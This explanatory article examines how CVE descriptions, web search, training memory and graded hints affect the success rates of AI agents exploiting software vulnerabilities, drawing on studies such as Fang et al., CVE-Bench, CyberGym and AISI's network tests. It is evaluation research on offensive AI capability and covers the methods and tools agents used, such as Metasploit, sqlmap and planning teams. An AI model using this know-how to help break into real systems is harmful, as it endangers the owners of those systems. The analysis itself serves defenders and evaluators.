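# How access to advisories, documentation and the internet changes AI exploitation results

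## What an exploitation agent can be told, look up or remember

An AI exploitation test measures whether an AI system can break into software that has a known security flaw. Researchers run a copy of the vulnerable program on machines they control, give the system a goal such as reading a protected file, and check whether it succeeded. Government agencies, AI companies and academics run these tests to learn how much an attacker could do with the same system.

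An agent's exploitation score depends heavily on the information it has about a flaw at the start and what it can look up along the way. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 flaws when given their public descriptions and 7% without them. Interpreting either number requires knowing what a public description contains and how else the model could have obtained the same information.

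### Flaws, advisories and exploits

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, defines a vulnerability as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy. The policy can be unwritten. For example, customers of a shop's website should not be able to read each other's addresses, so any defect, bad setting or unforeseen interaction between systems that lets them do so is a vulnerability.

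The CVE Program, an international cataloguing effort, assigns identifiers such as CVE-2024-4223 to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and publishes a short record describing each one. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) carries the same descriptions. People use "CVE" for the identifier, the record, the whole list and the programme itself, and the CVE Program's *Terminology* marks the term on its own as ambiguous. In writing about AI tests, it nearly always means a vulnerability that has such an identifier.

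An advisory is a public notice of a vulnerability. It identifies the product, the affected versions and the kind of flaw, and often gives the fix. The shortest form is the description in a CVE record. Longer advisories vary a lot, as CERT/CC points out. Some only warn that a product has a problem, while others include code that attacks it. A patch is the change to the program that removes the flaw.

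A proof of concept, or PoC, is an input or short program that triggers a vulnerability without necessarily doing harm. An exploit uses the vulnerability to achieve a real effect, such as running the attacker's code or reading protected data. CERT/CC uses "exploit" more broadly, to include programs that only show that the flaw exists. Tests usually need the narrower sense. For example, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) includes 40 critical-severity vulnerabilities in web applications and counts an attempt as a success only if it achieves one of eight effects, such as changing the database or logging in as the administrator.

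### The life of one vulnerability

CVE-2024-4223 is a flaw in Tutor LMS, a plugin that adds online courses to WordPress websites. The CVE Program's *CVE-2024-4223* (2024) lists Villu Orav as the finder. When Orav discovered the flaw, Orav may have been the only person who knew about it. An attacker could already read the plugin's public source code but had nothing that pointed to a flaw in it.

The usual next step is a private report. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes coordinated disclosure as today's de facto practice. An intermediary helps the finder and the vendor work together, and the vendor gets a fixed period to release a patch before anyone publishes. Two older practices are still occasionally used. In direct disclosure, the finder and the vendor negotiate privately and may never tell anyone else. In full disclosure, the finder publishes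 immediately, sometimes without warning the vendor. Wordfence, a WordPress security company, reserved the CVE identifier for the Tutor LMS flaw on 26 April 2024. A reserved identifier has no published record, so outsiders still could not learn about the flaw from it.

The patch then gives outsiders their first information about the flaw. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions below 2.7.1 as affected in its entry *CVE-2024-4223* (2024). In an open-source project, anyone can read a code change once the developers publish it, even if they haven't explained the reason for it. According to *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), vendors released the fix before disclosing the flaw in 242 cases, 77.56% of the sample, with an average gap of 16.63 days. During that gap, an attacker who studies code changes may know more than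 one who waits for advisories. In seven cases the vendor disclosed the flaw first, and the fix followed after 40 days on average.

CVE-2024-4223 was disclosed on 15 May 2024, and its CVE record appeared the next day. An attacker could then read the record's description of the flaw and follow its links to Wordfence's advisory and the patch (record republished in GCVE, 2024). The patch is probably the most useful of the three for building an exploit, since it shows which lines the vendor thought needed changing. Zhu and colleagues used it to locate the flaw when they had to build a working exploit to prove that their task was solvable. Setting up an application and reproducing its exploit typically took them 5 to 24 person-hours.

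A published patch fixes a website only once its owner installs it, and many owners are slow to do so. Fang and colleagues use "one-day vulnerability" for a flaw that is already public but still present in a running system.

The last stage is a public exploit. CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* defines this as a method published in enough detail for others to reproduce, which includes PoC code on a widely available site but not an exploit that its owner keeps private. An attacker can then copy and adapt the public exploit, and needs to discover very little. On 16 May, the day the record for CVE-2024-4223 came out, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation, so the vulnerability seems not to have reached this stage by then.

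Real cases do not always follow this order. CERT/CC's model tracks six yes-or-no facts about a vulnerability: whether the vendor knows, whether a fix is ready, whether users have deployed it, whether the public knows, whether an exploit is public, and whether anyone has observed attacks. A vendor cannot prepare a fix for a flaw it has not heard of, and users cannot deploy a fix that does not exist, so only four combinations of the first three facts are possible. The other three can each be yes or no, which makes eight combinations and 4 × 8 = 32 possible states in all. In some of these states, an exploit is public while the vendor still has no fix.

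### What the description contains and what it leaves out

The CVE description of the Tutor LMS flaw is two sentences long. It lists the product, the affected versions (all up to and including 2.7.0), the cause ("a missing capability check on multiple functions") and the consequence, which is that attackers can add, modify or delete data without logging in. A capability check is code that checks whether the current user has permission for an action. Elsewhere, the record gives a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

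The description helps an agent attacking a WordPress site a lot. The site has a core system, a visual theme and perhaps a dozen plugins, any of which could contain any kind of mistake. The description lets the agent concentrate on one plugin and one kind of mistake, without trying to obtain a login first.

However, the description does not identify the functions or give their number beyond "multiple". It also leaves out how a visitor's request reaches them and what the request would have to contain, and it includes no working example. The agent has to work this out by probing the site, or by reading the source code or the patch if it can get them.

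This is normal for a CVE record. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require an affected product, the type or cause of the flaw, a prose description and at least one public reference. They require function names only as far as readers need them to tell one vulnerability from another, and they do not require exploit code. The public reference must be online by the time the record appears, so an agent with the identifier and a web connection is usually one link away from a second document about the flaw.

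### Agents, harnesses and scores

An agent here is a language model that can use tools, read the results and choose its next action based on them. Fang and colleagues built one in only 91 lines of code, with a web browser, web search, a terminal, a file editor and a code interpreter. The harness is everything around the model in a test: the tools, the instructions, the target and the network connections. Some harnesses connect the agent only to the target, while others give it access to the whole internet.

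Many earlier tests used capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from security competitions. The organisers hide a string of text, the flag, in a target built for the task, and players submit the flag to prove they succeeded. These tasks are easy to grade, but Fang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both thought them too artificial and used CVEs in real software instead.

Agents do not behave identically from one attempt to the next, so testers run each task several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

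1 − (1 − p)^k

which climbs quickly with k. The 87% that Fang and colleagues report for GPT-4 is a pass@5 figure. Averaged over single attempts, the same agent succeeded 40% of the time. Had every flaw been equally hard, a 40% chance per attempt would have produced a pass@5 of about 92%; the real figure is lower because the agent never solved two of the flaws at all.

Testers also have to decide how much to tell the agent. In the one-day setting of CVE-Bench, the agent gets the NVD description of the vulnerability along with its task. In the zero-day setting, it gets only the task and must find the vulnerability itself.

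The name "zero-day setting" can mislead. Outside AI testing, a zero-day is a flaw that has no patch yet, often because the vendor doesn't know about it. Zhu and colleagues drew all 40 of their vulnerabilities from CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024, and they use the same 40 in both settings. The settings differ in whether the agent's instructions include a short text that anyone can read online. The zero-day setting is also easier than a real hunt for unknown flaws, because the agent is told to exploit a vulnerability in the application it faces and one is certainly there, whereas someone searching new software can't be sure it has one.

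### Supplied, retrieved or remembered

Take a single fact: Tutor LMS up to version 2.7.0 lacks a permission check. It can reach an agent through three channels.

A tester can paste the description into the prompt. The agent can also find it during the run by searching for the plugin's name and version, which would not take much searching because INCIBE and GCVE both carry the CVE Program's wording unchanged. Or the model can remember it, if its training data included the description or some discussion of it.

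Withholding the vulnerability description from the prompt does not by itself stop an agent from looking it up or remembering it. Fang and colleagues list web search among their agent's tools and do not report disabling it when they removed the description, so the agent may have been able to find the text online. Their paper does not establish how often, if ever, it did so.

Memory is the hardest channel to control because testers cannot turn it off in the harness. Instead, they pick vulnerabilities published after the model's knowledge cut-off, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The version of GPT-4 that Fang and colleagues used had a cut-off of 6 November 2023, and 11 of their 15 vulnerabilities came after it. This protection weakens as newer models are tested. The CVE-Bench vulnerabilities were new to any model with a cut-off in early 2024, but a model with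 a cut-off in 2025 may have learned from months of copies, commentary and patches. The zero-day setting would then be easier for the newer model, even with identical test files.

### Measuring the effect of access

The value of a source of information to an agent is its access effect:

access effect = S(with) − S(without)

Here S is the success rate, and the two runs differ only in that source of information. The model, tasks, tools, time limit and number of attempts must all match. The number of attempts is easy to overlook, but it changes the size of the measured effect. Suppose a description raises an agent's chance on every task from 10% to 20% per attempt. The access effect is 10 percentage points on single attempts, but 26 points at pass@5, where the score rises from 41% to 67%.

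A worse problem arises when two channels change together. The figures below are invented and show three agents, each with and without the CVE description and with and without web search.

| What the agent has | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Description only | 50% | 15% | 50% |
| Web search only | 15% | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 55% | 55% | 55% |

All three agents gain 45 points between the "neither" and "both" conditions, but the gains come from different sources, which a tester who runs only those two conditions would miss. Agent A gets nearly all of its gain from the description and hardly uses the web. Agent B gets little from the description and a great deal from searching, perhaps because it finds PoC code. Agent C does equally well with either, as one would expect if it mostly used the web to look up the missing description.

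Agent C also shows that the same source of information can have different access effects. The description adds 40 points to the agent's score without web search and 5 points with it. A published effect is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports what else the agent could reach.

Memory can distort the table further, since an agent whose model learned the description in training does not belong in the row marked "neither". Testers cannot fill in the missing rows by deleting what a model remembers. They can compare its scores on vulnerabilities from before and after its training cut-off, but the newer ones may be easier or harder to exploit.

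## GPT-4 with and without the CVE description, and where that result stands now

In April 2024, Fang and colleagues published the experiment behind the 87% and 7% figures and concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. The experiment was small, and the conclusion is open to dispute because the agent may have had more help with exploiting than the word "description" suggests, and it may have failed without a description for reasons other than the difficulty of finding the flaw.

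### The 2024 experiment

Fourteen of the 15 flaws had CVE identifiers. The other, ACIDRain, came from an academic paper on attacks that exploit the timing of simultaneous database operations. Most of the flaws were in web applications, and a few were in Python packages and container software, which runs programs in isolated compartments. Eight were rated high or critical in severity.

Fang and colleagues could test GPT-4 only on flaws they managed to reproduce in open-source software, and they list vague CVE descriptions as one reason some attempts failed. This probably raised GPT-4's score with the description a little, because flaws with unhelpful descriptions were less likely to be included.

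The agent's instructions encouraged it to be creative, keep going and try different approaches. The researchers ran it with ten different models, made five attempts per flaw, and checked by hand whether each attempt had worked.

With the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none. Two widely used scanning tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also found none, though the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages. According to Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 failed on one flaw because the application relied on JavaScript menus that the agent could not operate, and it may have failed on the other because the detailed description was in Chinese while the agent's instructions were in English.

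GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws published after its knowledge cut-off (82%) and all four of the older ones. It may have been helped by remembering the older flaws from training, but four cases are too few to tell. The nine successes on newer flaws are better evidence that the agent could exploit flaws missing from its training data.

The researchers then removed the description and ran GPT-4 again. It exploited one flaw out of 15.

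### How much 15 flaws can show

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit an observed result reasonably well. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives an interval of roughly 62% to 96% for 13 successes out of 15, and roughly 1% to 30% for one success out of 15.

The two ranges do not overlap, and the evidence is stronger than they suggest because both conditions used the same flaws. GPT-4 must have exploited at least 12 of them only when it had the description, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall difference.

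The size of the effect is much less certain. The agent's true success rate without a description could have been 2% or 25%, a difference that matters to someone defending a website. The intervals also account only for chance in a small sample, not for how the researchers chose the flaws, so we can infer little from them about software that is closed-source or hard to install.

### Was finding the flaw the hard part?

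Fang and colleagues read the drop from 87% to 7% as a sign that "determining the vulnerability is extremely challenging". They found that, without the description, GPT-4 had correctly identified five of the 15 vulnerabilities (33.3%) but exploited only one of those five.

If finding the flaw were the only obstacle, an agent that had found one should exploit it about as often as an agent that was told about it. The expected success rate would be

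5/15 × 13/15 ≈ 29%

or about four flaws. The agent managed one. Finding was clearly difficult, since GPT-4 missed ten flaws completely, but on this calculation something else also went wrong with the five it found.

One weakness of this calculation is that both fractions are pass@5 figures, and an agent that identifies a flaw in only one of its five attempts gets only one chance to exploit it. With the description, GPT-4 succeeded in 40% of single attempts. If it identified each of the five flaws just once, it would be expected to exploit about two of them, or 13% of the set, and would exploit one or none about a third of the time by chance. If it identified each flaw in all five attempts, the probability of one or no successes would be only about 0.1%. Fang and colleagues do not report how many attempts identified each flaw, so the shortfall could be due to bad luck, a real second obstacle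 or both.

A second obstacle may have been the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. The agent filled it quickly. An average run used about 347,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input, mostly full web pages and terminal logs, and produced only 1,700 tokens of output. The agent took 24.3 actions on average with the description and 21.3 without it. Finding a flaw and then exploiting it should take more actions than exploiting it alone, so the researchers suspected that the context window was ending the longer task early.

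The action counts fit that explanation but do not establish it. One successful attack with the description took 100 actions, 70 of them spent moving around a WordPress site, so the window did not stop every run at twenty-odd actions. The averages also combine successful and failed runs, and an agent that gave up early would produce a low average too. The researchers did not publish the more useful figure, the length of the runs in which GPT-4 found the flaw but failed to exploit it.

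GPT-4 also committed too early to one kind of attack. Without the description of a flaw in flusity-CMS, a program for managing websites, it would list several possible kinds, choose one, and try variations of it without going back to the others. This looks more like poor planning than a lack of hacking skill, and it would mainly affect finding flaws.

"Identified" may also include imprecise findings, since Fang and colleagues do not define how precise an identification had to be. An agent might correctly suspect that a site mishandles user input without knowing which page is at fault, whereas a CVE description sometimes names the page.

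One of the paper's percentages also appears to be wrong. It reports that GPT-4 found 55.6% of the 11 flaws published after its cut-off, but no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage (five would be 45.5% and six would be 54.5%). Five out of nine does, and GPT-4 exploited nine post-cut-off flaws when given the description, so the researchers may have used the wrong denominator. In that case, all five flaws that GPT-4 found were newer than its training data, and memory would not explain how it found them. This is a guess from the arithmetic that the published figures cannot confirm.

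### The objection from public exploits

Within days, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) challenged the other half of the conclusion, that GPT-4 is good at exploiting a flaw once it has the description. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, he pointed out that the agent could search the web. He looked for public exploits and found them for 11 of the flaws. Most were only a few lines long, and each was linked from the flaw's entry in the National Vulnerability Database, which was often the first Google result. He thought the agent was probably finding and adapting existing exploits, and that this showed GPT-4's value for automation but not that it could write exploits.

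Rohlf also ran a small test in which he gave GPT-4 a CVE description with no way to search. It failed because the description left out a value that the public exploits contain. The detail he mentions matches the flaw in runc, a program for running containers. The agent that Fang and colleagues built exploited that flaw in 10.6 actions on average, fewer than for any other flaw in the set. The agent could have been quick because it looked up the answer, or because the flaw is easy to exploit, since the runc exploit is a single command.

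The objection shows that the agent could have copied exploits, but not that it did. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so he had found nothing to copy for at least two of the 13. The other nine models ran in the same framework and exploited nothing, so access to public exploits was not enough by itself. Even GPT-4 failed in 60% of its attempts. Adapting a published exploit to a running system evidently took some skill, though less than writing one from a two-sentence description.

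The objection also changes what the 80-point gap measures. The agent had web search in both conditions, but it knew what to search for only when it had a description naming the product and the flaw. The gap therefore includes the effect of whatever the description allowed the agent to find, which may have helped more than the description itself. This might also explain why GPT-4 exploited so few of the flaws it found unaided, because an agent that suspects a weakness in a form still has no CVE identifier to look up.

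Logs of the agent's searches would settle the question, but the researchers published neither logs nor code, and they withheld their prompts from the public at OpenAI's request. They do not seem to have replied to Rohlf in print, but their next experiment did restrict searching.

### Teams of agents

Two months later, a group that included all four original authors tried to improve the agent's performance without the description. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single agent with a team. A planning agent explores the website and decides what to try and where. A manager agent then assigns the work to specialists, each with instructions and tools for one kind of attack, and passes on information from earlier attempts. If one specialist fails, the manager can call another, so the team does not get stuck on its first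 idea as the single agent had.

The researchers tested the team of agents on 14 web vulnerabilities, all newer than the version of GPT-4 they used, and checked by hand that the agents did not search for the flaws online. The agents exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts at each, and 18% of single attempts succeeded. *AutoPentest* (2025) reports 53% on 15 flaws for the same system, a figure that seems to come from an earlier version of the researchers' paper.

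Zhu and colleagues also tested the older single agent on the same flaws, with and without descriptions. The team's pass@5 score was twice that of the single agent without a description, which puts the single agent at about 21%. With a description, the single agent scored up to 1.8 times as high as the team, or about 76%. The description therefore raised the single agent's score by roughly 55 percentage points, compared with 80 in the first experiment. The team closed about 21 points of that 55-point gap without seeing any description.

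The gain supports the view that poor planning was part of the original problem. When the researchers removed the planning structure and called specialists at random, the pass@5 score fell to a sixth of its previous value. In one run on the flusity-CMS site, for example, the manager tried two kinds of attack, identified the administration page as a promising target, and sent a third specialist there, which exploited the flaw.

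Finding the flaw was still a serious obstacle. The team of agents never exploited a flaw in alf.io, a ticket-reservation system, because the vulnerable address appeared nowhere on the website. The single agent had exploited the same flaw in the first experiment, when it had the CVE description. The team also failed to exploit a second flaw, because the vulnerable part of the site had no visible input fields for the agents to notice.

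Each specialist on the team had five or six documents that the researchers had collected from the web. The researchers describe these as relevant to "the specific vulnerability at hand". That probably means the kind of flaw, since each specialist handled one kind, but it could mean something closer to an advisory. Removing the documents cut the success rate on single attempts by about half. The prompts also supplied whatever an attack required, such as a user account.

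The experiment also does not fully answer Rohlf's objection. Zhu and colleagues mention the ban on searching when they describe the team's agents. They reused the single agent from the first experiment, where it had web search, and do not say whether they removed it. The agent's 76% may therefore reflect the same help from public exploits as the original 87%.

The cost per successful exploit is another measure of the description's value. In the first experiment, GPT-4 with the description cost $3.52 per run and $8.80 per success. The team cost $4.39 per run, not much more, but $24.40 per success because it failed more often. The two experiments used different flaws, so the comparison is only approximate.

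### Finding and exploiting, measured separately

The 2024 experiments left open whether finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it, because an agent that failed to find a flaw never got the chance to exploit it. In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) first required agents to name the CVE identifier of the flaw in a target. If an agent named the wrong one, the researchers gave it the correct identifier and let it try to exploit the flaw. The targets were 70 deliberately vulnerable web systems from two public collections.

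They ran two open-source agent frameworks with two newer models. In some runs, the agents also had a knowledge base with proof-of-concept code templates.

| Framework and model | Named the flaw, no knowledge base | Exploited it, no knowledge base | Exploited it, with knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI, Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 61.4% | 81.4% |
| Hexstrike-AI, GPT-5 | 47.1% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
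| CyberStrikeAI, Gemini 3 Pro | 61.4% | 55.7% | 77.1% |
| CyberStrikeAI, GPT-5 | 45.7% | 44.3% | 64.3% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that finding flaws is the bottleneck, contrasting a success rate of up to 90% for exploitation with about 50% for identification. The 90% comes from a further test on 50 of the flaws, in which the best agent had the PoC templates, while the 50% comes from agents without them. The difference nearly disappears when agents have the same information for both tasks. In the table, agents without the knowledge base named 46% to 61% of the flaws and exploited 44% to 61% once they had the identifier.

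These agents were also much better than GPT-4 at exploiting the flaws they found. Yu and colleagues tested five frameworks on 50 flaws without the knowledge base, for a total of 250 cases. The agents named the correct flaw in 134 cases and eventually exploited it in 142. The paper reports 51 cases in which an agent failed to name the flaw but exploited it after being told. If those 51 all belong to this test, as their place in the paper suggests, the agents exploited 91 of the 134 flaws they had named themselves, or 68%, compared with one in five for GPT-4.

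Naming a CVE identifier, however, differs somewhat from finding an unknown flaw in new software, where there is no list to match the flaw against. To name the identifier, an agent has to recognise a flaw that is already in the catalogue, and a model that read about well-known flaws in training has a large advantage.

### What 2026 systems do without an advisory

Two other tests from 2026 show how well newer models perform when they aren't told which flaw to attack. Neither repeats the 2024 comparison, because neither tested the same models both with and without a description of the flaw, so they don't show how much a description would help.

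*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 300 servers. Each server ran one program with a known CVE and one or three other programs with no known flaws. The agent was given the server's network address and told to gain control of it, with about 40 minutes or 40 steps per attempt. It had no web search or CVE database. A model passed a server if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

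The weakest model, Qwen2.5-72B, broke into 10.7% of the servers that had three extra programs. The strongest, Gemini 3 Pro, broke into 69.3% of the servers that had one. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind at 68.0%. The extra programs made little difference, so these agents had little trouble picking out the vulnerable program from a few harmless ones.

The rise from GPT-4's 7% without a description to 69% may be a smaller advance than it looks, because the agents that scored 69% had Metasploit. It scans for flaws and contains a large library of ready-made exploits, so an agent that recognised a program and its version could look for a matching exploit and run it. Gemini 3 Pro did this with a flaw that became public in April 2025, three months after the model's knowledge cut-off. Luo and colleagues describe such flaws as previously unseen and unknown from the model's point of view. That is true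 of the model's training, but the agent had an exploit for the flaw in Metasploit. The 2024 agents had no comparable help, and when Fang's group ran Metasploit against the flaws in their own tests, it found none of them.

The test was also less varied than 300 servers suggests, because Luo and colleagues built them all from 30 CVEs, using each on ten servers. If 150 servers were independent cases, the 95% interval around 69.3% would be about 62% to 76%. If a model tends to succeed or fail on the same flaw regardless of what else is running, the effective sample size is closer to 30 and the interval widens to about 51% to 83%.

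The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) removed both the advisory and the library match in its tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and published the results in December 2026. AISI gave the network stronger defences than in its earlier tests and did not plant a route through it, so there was no intended flaw to describe. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that the models were told to take control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network but were given no hints about how to do it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that "all evaluations were performed with the internet off".

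OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the objective in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, which may be the time of the fastest run. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The GPT-4 agent, by contrast, picked one kind of attack and stayed with it.

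AISI's caveats are substantial, though. A fault in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they still had no login credentials. AISI, as quoted by Mathur, calls this "assumed compromise", meaning the attacker is already partly inside. The network had automated protection on its computers but no people watching for an attack, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in security features for technical reasons. The software was also missing recent patches, so some of its flaws may have been publicly known. All 23 successes came from a single network, so they are good evidence that the models could reliably break into that network but weaker evidence about any other.

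Some of these conditions made the test easier than a real attack, but others made it harder. A real attacker would have had internet access. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor", and AISI thinks that larger budgets, better tools or a person guiding the agent could have improved them.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely deployed software and mobile systems, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. No advisory exists for flaws like these, so a tester can't supply one, and a model can't look one up or remember it.

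## What each further piece of information adds

Some tests run the same tasks at several information levels, each giving the agent more information than the last, to show which facts help. Comparing scores only with and without a CVE description cannot separate the effects of the individual facts in the description.

### What the steps contain

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built the largest of these tests from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. Most are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, and the agent has to write a PoC that makes the program crash. There are four levels:

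- Level 0 gives the source code of the vulnerable version and nothing about the flaw.
- Level 1 adds a short description, typically about 24 words long, with details such as the flaw's approximate location, type and cause.
- Level 2 adds a crash trace, a record of the functions, files and line numbers that the program had reached when a known PoC crashed it.
- Level 3 adds the patch and the source code of the fixed version.

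Level 3 puts the agent in the position of an attacker who studies a new patch before most users have installed it.

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) adopted the idea of levels for attacks on running systems. For a web application, level 0 gives only the application's address, level 1 adds the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and level 2 adds the kind of flaw on each page. For a simulated company network, level 0 gives the address of an entry machine, level 1 adds a map of the network, and level 2 adds CVE identifiers and details of other weaknesses, such as where to find leaked passwords.

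*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws for which organisations paid the finders $10 to $30,485. The agent always has the source code and a running copy of the system. The first hint is the flaw's CWE, its category in a standard list of software weaknesses. The task that provides the most information gives the agent details of one specific flaw.

| Test | Lowest level | Next addition | Further additions |
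|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Address of the web application | CVE description | None |
| CyberGym | Source code | Description | Crash trace, then patch and fixed source code |
| AgentCyberRange, web | Address of the application | Addresses of vulnerable pages | Kind of flaw on each page |
| AgentCyberRange, networks | Address of the entry machine | Map of the network | CVE identifiers and other weaknesses |
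| BountyBench | Source code and a running system | Kind of flaw | More detail, up to one specific vulnerability |

At level 1, the AI gets a description of the flaw in CyberGym but only a list of pages or a network map in AgentCyberRange, so a gain from level 0 to level 1 means something different in each test.

The order in which the agent gets the hints also matters. BountyBench gives the kind of flaw when the agent has no other hint, while AgentCyberRange gives it when the agent already knows the page. An agent that knows the page can often work out the kind of flaw by trying a few inputs, so the hint probably helps less there. Each test uses only one order, so its results show how much a fact adds to the earlier ones, but not how much it would help alone.

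### What the description adds

Zhu and colleagues tested CVE-Bench with three agent frameworks, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each agent had five attempts at each of the 40 flaws, with up to 30 steps per attempt. The best score was 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting. The paper's introduction gives 13% as the best one-day score, but the results section and conclusion give 25%.

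These percentages correspond to five and ten flaws. Their 95% Wilson intervals, about 5% to 26% and 14% to 40%, overlap considerably. The 12-point difference also does not show how much the description helps any one agent, because the two best scores seem to come from different frameworks. Zhu and colleagues report that AutoGPT, a general-purpose framework, did better over five attempts without the description than with it. No agent scored above 13% without the description, so AutoGPT must have scored less than 13% with it, and another framework must have reached 25%. That framework was probably the team of agents from the group's 2024 experiment, since the third framework did much worse than the other two.

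AutoGPT surprisingly did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that, without the description, it could find and exploit easier flaws than the one described. These attacks counted because CVE-Bench accepts any of its eight effects as a success, regardless of which flaw caused it. An agent with the description is likely to spend its attempts on the flaw described, even if an easier one is available. Repeated attempts may strengthen this effect, because five attempts without a description can target different flaws and only one has to work, while five attempts at the same hard flaw are likely to fail for the same reason.

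The paper's example is a payroll application. The CVE description concerns a flaw on the page for payroll items, but AutoGPT got in through a flaw in the login form, which an attacker encounters first. The paper is inconsistent about whether AutoGPT had the description. The results section uses this case to explain AutoGPT's success without the description, but the case study places it in the one-day setting, which would mean AutoGPT had the description and still exploited a different flaw.

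An agent's tools can also change how much a description helps. Zhu and colleagues gave the team of agents sqlmap, a program that automatically finds and exploits SQL injection, a common flaw that lets a visitor's input alter a website's database commands. Reading the database made up 68% of the team's successes without the description and 30% with it. Because sqlmap could find this kind of flaw unaided, the description probably helped more with other kinds. A better scanner would then make the description less helpful, at least for the flaws that the scanner covers.

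CyberGym tests the same step with source code available. In 2025, adding the description raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.5% of the tasks (level 0) to about 9.4% (level 1). The description helped partly by giving the agent something to search for, since the median project has 387,491 lines of code. In one successful run that Wang and colleagues report, the description named the vulnerable function and the condition that triggers the flaw. The agent searched the code for those words, found the function and a sample file in the right format, and altered the file until the program crashed.

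Among the 142 flaws disclosed after GPT-4.1's knowledge cut-off, the agent solved five at level 0 and eight at level 1, which adds the description. That is a gain of only about 2 percentage points, but a difference of three tasks is too small to show whether descriptions help less with flaws that a model hasn't seen in training.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best level 1 result in the 2025 paper was 22.0%, by GPT-5 on a subset of 300 tasks. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, November 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 85.3% at level 1 on the full set, with one attempt per task, a four-hour limit and no web search. Further hints, such as a crash trace or a patch, could add at most 14.7 points to that score. Ding and Wu ran only level 1, so their result doesn't show how much of the score depended on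 the description.

BountyBench has the widest gap between scores with little information and scores with a lot, but its tasks also differ in other ways. In the Detect task, the agent has to find and exploit any flaw in the system, while in the Exploit task it gets details of a particular flaw. The best scores within three attempts were 12.5% on Detect and 67.5% on Exploit, again by different agents. OpenAI's Codex CLI with o3, which had the best Detect score, scored 47.5% on Exploit, a gap of 35 points for the same agent.

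Part of those 35 points comes from a clearer goal. For the Exploit task, Zhang and colleagues also give the agent the program that checks for success and any other information the exploit requires. One of the flaws they use is in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, and lets a user delete someone else's project. In the Exploit task, the agent receives the identifier of the project it has to delete. In the Detect task, the agent has user accounts to work with but must realise that deleting projects is worth testing.

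### Knowing where to look

AgentCyberRange treats a web flaw's location and its kind as separate pieces of information. Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and agent framework on 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications. The best combination, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, found and exploited 16.1% of the flaws when given only the application's address and 33.0% when given more concrete hints.

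Most of the improvement in the web tasks came from giving agents the addresses of the vulnerable pages. Liu and colleagues report that this hint raised scores by up to 21.81 percentage points, or 24 of the 110 flaws. They found that also giving agents the kind of flaw brought smaller and less consistent gains. The 21.81 points exceed GPT-5.5's total gain from the hints, so either another agent benefited more from the addresses or GPT-5.5 did worse when it was also given the kind of flaw.

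The failures fit this explanation, since agents often stayed on the obvious pages and never reached the vulnerable ones. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions (such as clicks or form submissions) away from the starting page, but 11% of those six away. Flaws deep inside an application may also be harder to exploit once found, so distance may not account for the whole drop.

The design of the test probably makes knowing a flaw's location more valuable than it would be in an average web application. Liu and colleagues planted 36 of the 110 flaws themselves, behind other parts of the application, to test exploration. The scoring also contributes, because an agent gets credit only if its attack uses an address on the researchers' list, and agents sometimes found real flaws that weren't listed. In ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows, GPT-5.5 discovered a previously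 unknown flaw that let an attacker write files where they shouldn't, but this did not count towards its score. Giving an agent the list of addresses therefore helps partly because it shows which flaws count.

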